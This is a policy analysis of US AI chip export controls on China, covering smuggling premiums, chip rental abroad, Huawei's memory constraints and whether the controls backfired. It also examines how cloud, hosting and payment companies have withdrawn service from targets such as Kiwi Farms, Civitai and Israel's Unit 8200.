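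In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. These statements are about what Nvidia knew, which matters for its legal liability, and they could be true even if there was a great deal of smuggling. Huang also said no company could stop smuggling alone. A chip may pass through several owners after Nvidia sells it, and Nvidia has a contract only with the first.

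### What does smuggling cost the buyer?

Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Premiums vary widely between deals. One broker sold about $180 million of equipment for $230 million, a premium of 28%, while in another case about $50 million of equipment sold for $103 million. At 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, a fixed budget buys between half and two-thirds as many chips.

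In the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, the equipment cost about $17,000 per H100-equivalent at the manufacturer's price. At that rate, 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost around $11 billion through normal channels, and a premium of 50% to 100% would have added $5.5 billion to $11 billion for Chinese buyers. Even that large an added cost did not make computing power scarce for everyone. CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* article that found Nvidia's AI chips cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

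The premium on smuggled chips also limits the conditions that the United States can attach to legal sales. Buyers will refuse any condition that costs them more than the premium plus what they would pay to avoid the other drawbacks of smuggled chips. The 25% tariff is below the usual premium, so it should not by itself drive H200 buyers to smugglers. Buyers who want the B200, which has about 2.5 times the H100's performance, may still turn to smugglers because they have little chance of getting a licence.

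Smugglers have got the newest chips into China within months of their release. Nvidia began shipping its Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, at the end of 2024. The Super Micro indictment dates the first diversions of B200s to April 2025, and by that summer the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip. The legal route was slower, with eight months passing between President Trump's announcement about the H200 and the first deliveries in China.

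Large-scale smuggling took longer to develop. CNAS thought the volume was still fairly low in late 2023, a year after the controls began. Until then, buyers could get the A800 and H800 legally, so they had little reason to pay a smuggler.

A buyer of smuggled chips gives up the manufacturer's support. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk is unsure how easily other engineers could repair it. Many sellers deal in small lots, and one told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A developer that wants tens of thousands of identical chips in one building would have to combine a hundred such orders or find one of the few large smugglers.

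Most of the legal risk falls on intermediaries outside China, because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips. American penalties for individuals include prison, but enforcement has been weak. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals, while the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls was $55 million. Congress has since raised the bureau's total budget by 23%. Stricter enforcement would probably raise the premium, since intermediaries would want more money to take a greater risk of prison.

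The H20 ban of April 2025 gives a rough measure of how much of a lost legal supply smuggling replaces. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of H20s in little more than a year, or about $3.6 billion a quarter. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold at least $1 billion of AI chips in China in the three months after the ban. If the ban had caused all of this trade, smuggling would have replaced about 28% of the lost H20 sales by value.

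The rate is very different when measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips amounted to about 44,000, roughly as many as H20 sales had supplied in an average quarter. The smuggled chips included many B200s, which do far more calculation per dollar than the H20. By this measure, smugglers replaced nearly all of the computing power from H20 sales, but the measure doesn't count memory, which was the H20's main strength.

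Neither calculation isolates the effect of the ban, because smugglers were already active before it. CNAS's estimate for 2024 averages 35,000 chips a quarter, more than the roughly 24,000 that $1 billion would buy. Some of the smuggling after April would have happened without the ban. But the ban may have increased demand for smuggled chips, since that demand appeared to fall when the United States lifted the ban in July.

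### Renting chips abroad

Renting avoids many of these problems. A non-Chinese company with a data centre in Malaysia could buy the latest Nvidia chips openly, get normal support and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. Export controls traditionally apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Until November 2026, data centres could therefore rent chips to Chinese companies that would have needed a licence to buy them.

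Since November 2023, Chinese-headquartered companies have needed a licence to buy advanced chips for their foreign subsidiaries. Exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that it did. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

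ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can rent computing power equivalent to 1,026,000 H100s, which makes rental the largest single route. ChinaTalk started with known projects, most of them in Southeast Asia, including facilities for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty concerns a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese firms, and none would say. The estimate measures access rather than ownership, and other customers may be able to use some of the same chips.

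ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use this capacity for large training runs, because data sent over long distances is delayed. That reason is weak, since most of the traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre, and the engineers can be far away. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the greater obstacle. If so, China's own rules make this route less useful to its developers.

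The United States changed its position on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, the capacity of about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies.

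The limit is low enough to cover any cluster built to train a frontier model. ChinaTalk's estimate of rented capacity is about 1,350 times the limit. Developers could still rent amounts below the limit from many unconnected data centres, which might be enough to run finished models but would be awkward for training a large one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is coercion aimed at the data-centre operator. An operator that plans to buy more Nvidia chips every year has much more to lose by refusing than one that has finished building and earns most of its revenue from a single Chinese customer.

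The government's legal authority over remote access is also less certain than its authority over shipments. The new rule still controls chips rather than access, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give the bureau explicit power over remote use.

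A week before the rule took effect, Chinese companies were hurrying to secure Nvidia capacity overseas, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Contracts signed in that rush will raise the figure for rented capacity just before the rule, so a simple before-and-after comparison would exaggerate any fall. Based on ChinaTalk's figures, the rule could remove at most 36% of China's computing power, and only if every operator complied and Chinese developers found no replacement.

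## Did export controls slow Chinese AI development?

Smuggling and foreign data centres have given China some of the computing power that export controls withheld, but later and at a higher price. China almost certainly has less computing power than it would have had without the controls. Its models are probably weaker as a result, though by much less than one would expect from the shortage of chips. Its government has also pushed harder for self-sufficiency, but analysts disagree about how far the controls caused this.

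### How much computing power is missing?

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, compared with 72% in the United States. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ChinaTalk puts the total for all of China at about 2.8 million, including chips rented abroad. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

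China would have to add chips very quickly to catch up. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, will make a little under twice as many chips in 2026 as in 2025.

These comparisons don't measure the effect of the controls, because American companies earn far more from AI and would probably have bought most of the world's chips anyway. The size of the withheld supply is a better guide. Nvidia will sell about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese companies could buy a tenth of them, they would gain 2.3 million in a single year, almost as many as ChinaTalk estimates they can use now.

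*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the American licensing terms of January 2026 would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. If the United States exported three million H200s, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

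The controls are not responsible for the whole shortfall, since Beijing has kept out many chips that Washington was willing to sell.

### Huawei's chips and their memory

Huawei's latest Ascend AI chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch's breakdown shows how much the chips depend on memory.

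| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory |

Together these chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will sell. Only 240,000 of them use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has only begun to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

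Processor dies, the parts of the chip that do the calculations, are easier to get than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of these dies a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend. Most of them would be useless without enough memory.

More Chinese memory will only partly close Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia's lead in calculations per gigabyte is growing. Epoch AI calculates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and that its chips do 2.7 times as many calculations for each gigabyte. Together these give Nvidia a lead of nearly 200 to 1 in total computing power. By 2028 the memory ratio should fall to 11, but the ratio of calculations per gigabyte should rise to 9, for a combined lead of about 100 to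 1. Huawei would then produce about a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese memory alone. Even if it also smuggled in ten times that much memory, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

These ratios depend on forecasts for factories that CXMT has not yet finished, and on the unit of comparison. Measured by how fast chips can move data in and out of memory, which matters more for running finished models, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese memory comes to 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

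Nvidia supplies the whole world, however, while Huawei mostly supplies China, so a small percentage of Nvidia's output can still matter a lot to Chinese developers. The 880,000 H100-equivalents Huawei will make in 2026 are nearly a third of ChinaTalk's estimate for the country.

### Do Chinese suppliers have half the market?

The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. The latest figures suggest that they have roughly done so. Figures from the market researcher IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), show that Nvidia had 34% of shipments in the first half of the year, Huawei had 28%, and four other Chinese suppliers had 19% between them. The named Chinese companies therefore had 47%. IDC tracks six more, which presumably account for some of the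 remaining 19%, so the Chinese share was between 47% and 66%. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts it above half.

Accounts of American companies' share of the Chinese AI chip market differ widely. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) said in June that they had "exactly zero market share" in China. That was close to the truth for the H200, because Chinese companies had bought none by mid-May, but IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped to China in the first half of the year. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products these were, or whether they included restricted ones such as the B200. Some may have been weaker models that need no licence, and buyers may have got around the rules to obtain others.

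That omission matters because a share of shipments counts weak and strong chips equally. By Epoch AI's figures, the average Ascend made in 2026 equals about 0.6 of an H100, so Huawei's 572,000 chips would amount to roughly 340,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would supply only about 100,000 if they were as weak as the H20, but about 2.6 million, nearly eight times Huawei's total, if they were as powerful as the average chip Nvidia sells worldwide.

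The domestic share can also rise while the total supply of chips shrinks. Nvidia's shipments to China were down 44% from the first half of 2025, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 to 572,000, which made up for about half of that loss, and other Chinese suppliers made up for some of the rest. We can therefore infer from a Chinese share of 50% that Nvidia has lost its dominance in China, but not that Chinese developers have as much computing power as they would have had from Nvidia.

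### Why controls on machines are different

Withholding chips reduces the computing power that Chinese developers have now, while withholding the machines that make chips reduces what Chinese factories can add later. The machine controls keep εS low in the leakage formula, because Chinese suppliers can't expand much when Nvidia's chips become unavailable and buyers offer more for a substitute. The controls on machines and memory cause much of Huawei's difficulty in replacing Nvidia.

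Chipmaking machines are also easier to control than chips. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and five companies dominate the wider market for chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. A finished chip passes through server makers, cloud companies and resellers, any of which can divert it. A lithography machine is harder to divert because it is the size of a bus, goes to one of a few known factories, and needs its maker's engineers to install and service it.

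The United States can't cut off China's access to chipmaking equipment alone. It accounts for 41% of the value added in that equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. If only American companies stopped selling, Chinese factories could buy many machines from Dutch and Japanese companies instead. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted exports since 2022, but American controls have tended to be stricter than those of allies, which has let foreign companies take over some of the sales that American companies lost.

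The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a second way to close that gap, by letting it require a licence for goods made abroad if their makers used certain American technology. A Dutch or Japanese company that ignored such a requirement could lose access to American parts and software, so its outside option is to build its machines without them. Allies still do less than Washington wants, and the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would extend this authority and press them to match American restrictions.

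The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have greatly limited the best chips China can make. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, while TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chip fits about 224 million. SMIC can get finer patterns from its older machines by exposing each layer several times, but this is slower, costs more and produces more defects. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the previous model.

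Other evidence for the effect is weaker. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 after the controls began, but that was only in October, so the controls can hardly explain most of the full-year fall.

China is also working on substitutes for foreign chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and local firms now supply 40% of the market for etching and thin-film machines. These gains probably come mostly from equipment for older kinds of chips. CSIS cites reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, partly with components from old ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce such machines commercially until after 2030. The American Action Forum compares the controls with those that the United States and its allies placed on the Soviet bloc,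 which delayed access to technology but didn't prevent it.

### Are Chinese models weaker as a result?

Chinese developers complain of a chip shortage. According to 凤凰网's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He said it was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up with a twentieth of the computing power. Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to blame a lack of chips rather than a lack of skill, but he was speaking in private and reportedly resented the leak of the transcript in July 2026. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, by a journalist who visited several Chinese AI companies, also concludes that shortages were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese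 AI industry.

Liang's figures imply that chips only partly determine a model's quality. If the leading developers' computing power grows 2.5 times a year, in line with world chip sales, a developer with a twentieth of it has what the leaders had a little over three years earlier. By Liang's account, DeepSeek was only 12 to 18 months behind, so other factors have made up for more than half of the disadvantage. On the usual tests, the best Chinese open-weight models are even closer, at three to ten months behind the best closed ones.

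Part of the explanation is efficiency. Many Chinese models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token, a short piece of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token of training text. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion at a time, and it was trained on 35 trillion tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) puts the total at about 10²⁵ operations. Using every parameter for every token would have taken about 33 times as many operations.

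Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites such gains to argue that chips are no longer the chokepoint the controls depend on, because developers adapt to shortages. Developers do adapt, but chips still matter because American developers can use the same methods, especially when Chinese companies publish them, and can apply them on far more hardware. Developers with the most chips gain the most from a method that halves the cost of training. Some Chinese developers have also trained on the outputs of American models, which would narrow the gap in test scores without any gain in efficiency.

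The shortage affects training new models more than running finished ones. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Huawei Ascend 950DTs when it runs a model, but eight to ten when it trains one. Running a model depends largely on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Huawei is less far behind on this. Training needs more raw calculation, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest.

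DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Meituan, however, reports that it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham finds this technically feasible and estimates that the final run would have taken about 33 days. LongCat still performs well below the leading models, and Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how many attempts failed.

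The same analysis estimates that a training run on the scale of Kimi K3 would take about 49 days with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five days with 50,000 GB300s. That six-week difference is too short to explain a lag of several months. But the final run may take a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a model, and developers use most of the rest to test ideas. A laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer of these experiments, which probably slows its progress more than the longer final run does.

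The controls can't account for the whole lag, since American developers were also ahead before October 2022. But even a Brookings article arguing that the controls have failed accepts that limits on computing power have left Chinese models months behind. Most plausibly, the controls set Chinese developers back some months at the frontier and had a larger effect on how many users they can serve. Nobody has good enough data on the years before the controls to make a firmer estimate.

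### Did the controls backfire?

The United States mostly used chip controls to deny China computing power, and never named a concession that would end them. China changed its policy anyway. According to CSIS, the Chinese government has told companies to avoid American AI chips unless absolutely necessary, and in 2024 it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Tang and Tran cite reports that some companies must buy Chinese chips in order to import foreign ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

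Critics say the controls hurt the United States by pushing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. CSIS argues that these companies had resisted decades of government pressure to do so because foreign chips were better, but changed course when they feared being cut off. Huawei gained revenue and technical feedback from customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks the feedback could matter a great deal, because Nvidia's software improved through years of customers reporting problems and Huawei's is still far behind.

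Brookings adds that Washington taught Beijing not to rely on American chips by banning the H20 and then permitting it again three months later. If Beijing expects another ban, it has good reason to accept worse chips now.

The reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency long before 2022. In 2014 and 2015 it began a programme that has received an estimated $150 billion in public money, with a target of supplying 70% of its own chips by 2025, but it reached about 30%. Brookings' own comparison supports this. China refused licences to Visa and Mastercard in the early 2000s so that a Chinese payment network could grow, although no American restriction had provoked it. On this view, Beijing would have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Huawei could take its place.

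The United States had some influence on China's policy even before 2022. The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and by 2023 the company was selling a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. A study that used 2022 as its starting point would count any effort provoked by the earlier ban as something China would have done anyway.

Both sides can explain most of what has happened since, so separating them requires evidence on which they disagree:

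- **The timing of purchases.** Chinese toolmakers had only about 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened, after years of subsidies, and 35% by 2025. If the controls caused the jump, buyers should have switched first in the products that Washington restricted or threatened to restrict.
- **Industries without controls.** Subsidies often take years to produce anything worth buying. If Chinese suppliers gained ground just as late and as fast in subsidised industries that faced no foreign controls, the timing in chips would prove little.
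- **Beijing's decisions.** Documents showing when officials decided to discourage Nvidia purchases, and why, would help more than any market figure. A plan from before 2022 to exclude Nvidia once Huawei was ready would favour the reply.

Export controls probably sped up China's existing policy of replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. Chinese companies have switched to domestic suppliers most visibly for older kinds of chips, which the AI controls don't cover. This suggests a broader policy than a response to those controls, although CSIS attributes part of the switch to companies' fear of future controls. The controls seem to have had an effect too, because Beijing let companies buy the H20 before the American ban and turned against the same chip within months of it. Huawei's products hadn't changed enough in that time to explain the reversal.

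Even so, faster self-sufficiency would mean that the controls increased China's computing power only if the extra Chinese chips outnumbered the foreign chips that China lost. They don't yet. Even if Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls, an assumption that greatly overstates the case that they backfired, its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would be fewer than the H200s available under the American licensing terms, which were themselves a restriction. The balance could change in the 2030s. With very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

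### Nvidia's opposition

Nvidia has repeatedly criticised the controls, and it had the most to lose from them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). He has said that the rules force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. This is the situation in Bapat and Kwon's model of sanctions, where a dominant seller resists the rules and its government enforces them weakly.

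The $50 billion figure makes Nvidia's immediate loss look larger than it is. Nvidia's data-centre business recently brought in more than twice that in a single quarter, and while chips are scarce it can sell most of what it can't sell to China to other customers. It has more to fear from Chinese developers learning to write software for Huawei's Ascend chips, because they may not return to Nvidia even if the rules change.

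Huang has also argued that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him as saying that China makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips, and asking why it couldn't just use four or ten times as many. But most mainstream chips are not AI chips, and a shortage of memory limits how many AI chips China can make. Chinese buyers also wouldn't pay smugglers up to twice the normal price for Nvidia's chips if they had plenty of their own. Huang's argument also weakens Nvidia's case for selling to China, because if its chips would add so little to what China has, selling them would do little to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

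The US government has twice relaxed the rules in Nvidia's favour, for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 that December. The model predicts such changes, but they don't prove that lobbying worked. President Trump called the H20 obsolete, and officials hoped that H200 sales would discourage Chinese companies from developing rival chips.

Enforcement also depends on Nvidia's help. According to Tang and Tran, the company has developed software that can detect which country a chip is operating in, though so far apparently only for its Blackwell generation. They report that Nvidia stresses it can't use the software to switch a chip off. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would require chip companies to verify that their products stay in locations the government has authorised.

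## What happens when a cloud, hosting or payment company withdraws service?

Unlike a government restricting chips, a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day by closing an account. The effect depends on whether another company will take the customer on and how long the move takes.

The table compares five cases. Parler was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members organise harassment. MrDeepFakes published fake sexual videos of real people. Civitai is a site where people share AI models that generate images. Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency.

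| Case | What the target lost | Possible substitutes | Interruption | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | Amazon's hosting | Smaller hosts | About five weeks | New host |
| Kiwi Farms, September to October 2022 | Protection from attacks, web addresses, network connections | Several at first, then very few | Two complete outages of about a week each | Half the activity at the end of 2022; its owner's own hosting company |
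| MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | A "critical" service from an unnamed provider | Unknown | Permanent | Site closed; deepfake activity rose on other sites |
| Civitai, May 2025 | Card payments | Specialist payment companies, cryptocurrency | Site stayed online | Ban on models of real people |
| Unit 8200, September 2025 | Some of Microsoft's cloud storage and AI services | Other large clouds | Unknown | Loss of Microsoft's AI tools; data reportedly moved elsewhere |

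All five cases became public disputes, so they are probably not typical. As with sanctions, the list omits targets that gave in to a private warning.

### What makes leaving a cloud provider costly

Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). One reason is that providers charge fees for moving data out, known as egress fees.

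The CMA's *Appendix M* calculates what British customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google would pay to move all their data once. The authority did not rely on what customers actually spend on such transfers, which could be low either because the fees are small or because they are so large that nobody moves. On average, the fees came to no more than 5% of a customer's cloud spending in each year of a typical three-year contract, or 10% if the customer paid everything in one year. The smallest customers would pay proportionately more. The calculation understates the burden on projects that mostly store data, but it ignores the discounts that many large customers negotiate.

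Fees of that size can hardly explain why so few customers move. Each provider's databases and tools work differently, so a customer that leaves has to adapt its software and retrain its staff. Companies that use Microsoft products such as Windows Server face another cost. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google more for some of its software than it charges some of its own cloud customers, and Amazon and Google pass on at least part of the difference.

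Many customers also promise to spend a set amount with one provider in return for a discount. The CMA concluded that rivals can still compete profitably for these customers, so these commitments seem to matter less than the technical barriers.

AI developers may also find that a rival cloud has no chips to spare. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented this kind of computing power, so its switching rate mostly describes companies with more ordinary needs. The rate also describes customers who were free to stay, so it is weak evidence of how well a customer copes when its provider withdraws service.

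Suppose moving to an equally good cloud at the same price would cost Brook, the translation company, $50,000 in egress fees and $400,000 in engineers' time. Its current provider could then impose a condition that costs Brook up to $450,000 in total. If the fees disappeared and AI coding tools halved the engineering work, that limit would fall to $200,000.

Switching between cloud providers is becoming easier, which will also help customers escape a provider's conditions on how they use its service. Regulators are encouraging switching to increase competition. In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft committed to removing egress fees for at least 180 days for British customers who switch, according to *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching. *UK watchdog says AWS and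 Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October the two companies had cut their fees but the CMA wanted further steps. The European Union will abolish switching charges from 12 January 2027, according to the CMA's *Appendix N*.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2022 Unit 8200 began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Lawfare, intelligence sources said the unit had concluded that its own infrastructure could not hold the calls of an entire population.

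The *Guardian* and two partner publications revealed the arrangement on 6 August 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August, noting that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September it disabled some of the cloud and AI services the unit used, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025).

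The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. It appears to have taken them out of a Dutch data centre within days of the *Guardian*'s article, about seven weeks earlier. The *Guardian*'s sources, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the volume at up to 8,000 terabytes. Moving that much in a week would require a steady 106 gigabits a second, which is fast but possible between large data centres. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented, so the destination remains unconfirmed.

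Stored recordings are the easiest part of such a system to move, because any large cloud can hold them. The unit also lost Microsoft's tools for large-scale data processing and analysis, and according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025), moving to another provider would likely take time. The cut-off therefore probably disrupted the analysis of calls more than their storage, but how long the disruption lasted is not public.

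The unit moved seven weeks before Microsoft's decision, so the decision cannot have caused the move, though the unit may have moved because it expected to lose access. It also had other reasons to leave once the story was out. Israeli officials had already worried that foreign courts might act against cloud companies over their work for the military, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*.

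There is no public sign that the unit stopped recording calls, so the evidence that the withdrawal coerced it is weak. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different purpose, telling staff that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Ending the service was enough to meet that purpose. Microsoft withdrew from only this use of its products and remained a major supplier to the rest of the Israeli military.

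### How Parler and Kiwi Farms found new suppliers

Amazon stopped hosting Parler in January 2021, days after a crowd of Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol. Parler came back online about five weeks later with a smaller host. Apple and Google had removed its app from their stores around the time Amazon stopped hosting it, so nobody can tell how many users it lost because of Amazon alone.

The forum Kiwi Farms lost far more suppliers. In August 2022 a member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist was a murderer, and armed officers went to her home. She then started a campaign to get technology companies to drop the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) traces what happened using the forum's posts, estimates of its web traffic and messages on the chat service Telegram. The first companies to leave had protected the forum against denial-of-service attacks,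 which knock a site offline by flooding it with traffic.

| Date in 2022 | Withdrawal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare ended its protection | Activity fell by about 20%; the forum stayed online at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor, ended its protection | The Russian address failed and activity fell much further |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection service, withdrew | The forum was completely offline from 19 to 26 September |
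| 23 October | Zayo, a major network operator, blocked the forum | The forum was offline for another week |

Each company that left made the next one more important. When Cloudflare withdrew, the forum could still rely on a competitor. After three such companies had left, the forum's operators set out to build their own protection from open-source software. They also moved the site to a hosting company that the forum's owner had founded, and sent its traffic through other networks.

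At the end of 2022 the forum had about half as many posts, active users and visits as before the campaign. About 87% of casual users had left. About half of the core users (the 9% who had written 80% of the posts) stayed and wrote nearly as much as before.

Kiwi Farms had been growing until the campaign, and activity on its main rival, Lolcow Farm, hardly changed, which suggests that the disruption caused the fall in forum posts. But some of the discussion had moved to Telegram. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together had more messages than the forum alone had before, so the fall in posts overstates the fall in discussion. The publicity also attracted nearly 1,500 new users, whose posts were at first much more toxic than those of existing members, according to an automated measure.

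Vu and colleagues report that the forum's activity later returned to its earlier level, although the forum spent May to July 2023 mainly on the dark web and then struggled to stay on the ordinary web. They had no data on offline harassment, so it is unclear whether the campaign made the forum's victims safer.

Harica, a Greek organisation, had unusual leverage over the forum Kiwi Farms because it is one of only two organisations that issue security certificates for dark-web sites. In May 2023 it gave Kiwi Farms three days to find a replacement, but postponed the decision after receiving a message about how few alternatives the forum had. Cloudflare, which had many competitors, had said that its withdrawal would only slow the forum down. A company may be more willing to withdraw service when customers can easily replace it, because withdrawing then has little effect.

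### The leverage of payment companies

Kiwi Farms lost Visa, Mastercard and PayPal in 2016 with no visible effect on its activity. A text forum with a determined owner can run on little money. Civitai was more exposed to a payment cutoff because it sells memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spend to generate images.

Civitai gave in to payment companies in stages. It first banned content such as depictions of incest and self-harm. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The site still lost its card processor, and from 23 May 2025 users could no longer buy Buzz or start memberships by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

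On 22 May Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people, including harmless ones. In its notice, *Policy Update* (2025), it said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies. Its earlier concessions had failed to keep its previous processor, and removing this content gave it only a chance of finding a replacement.

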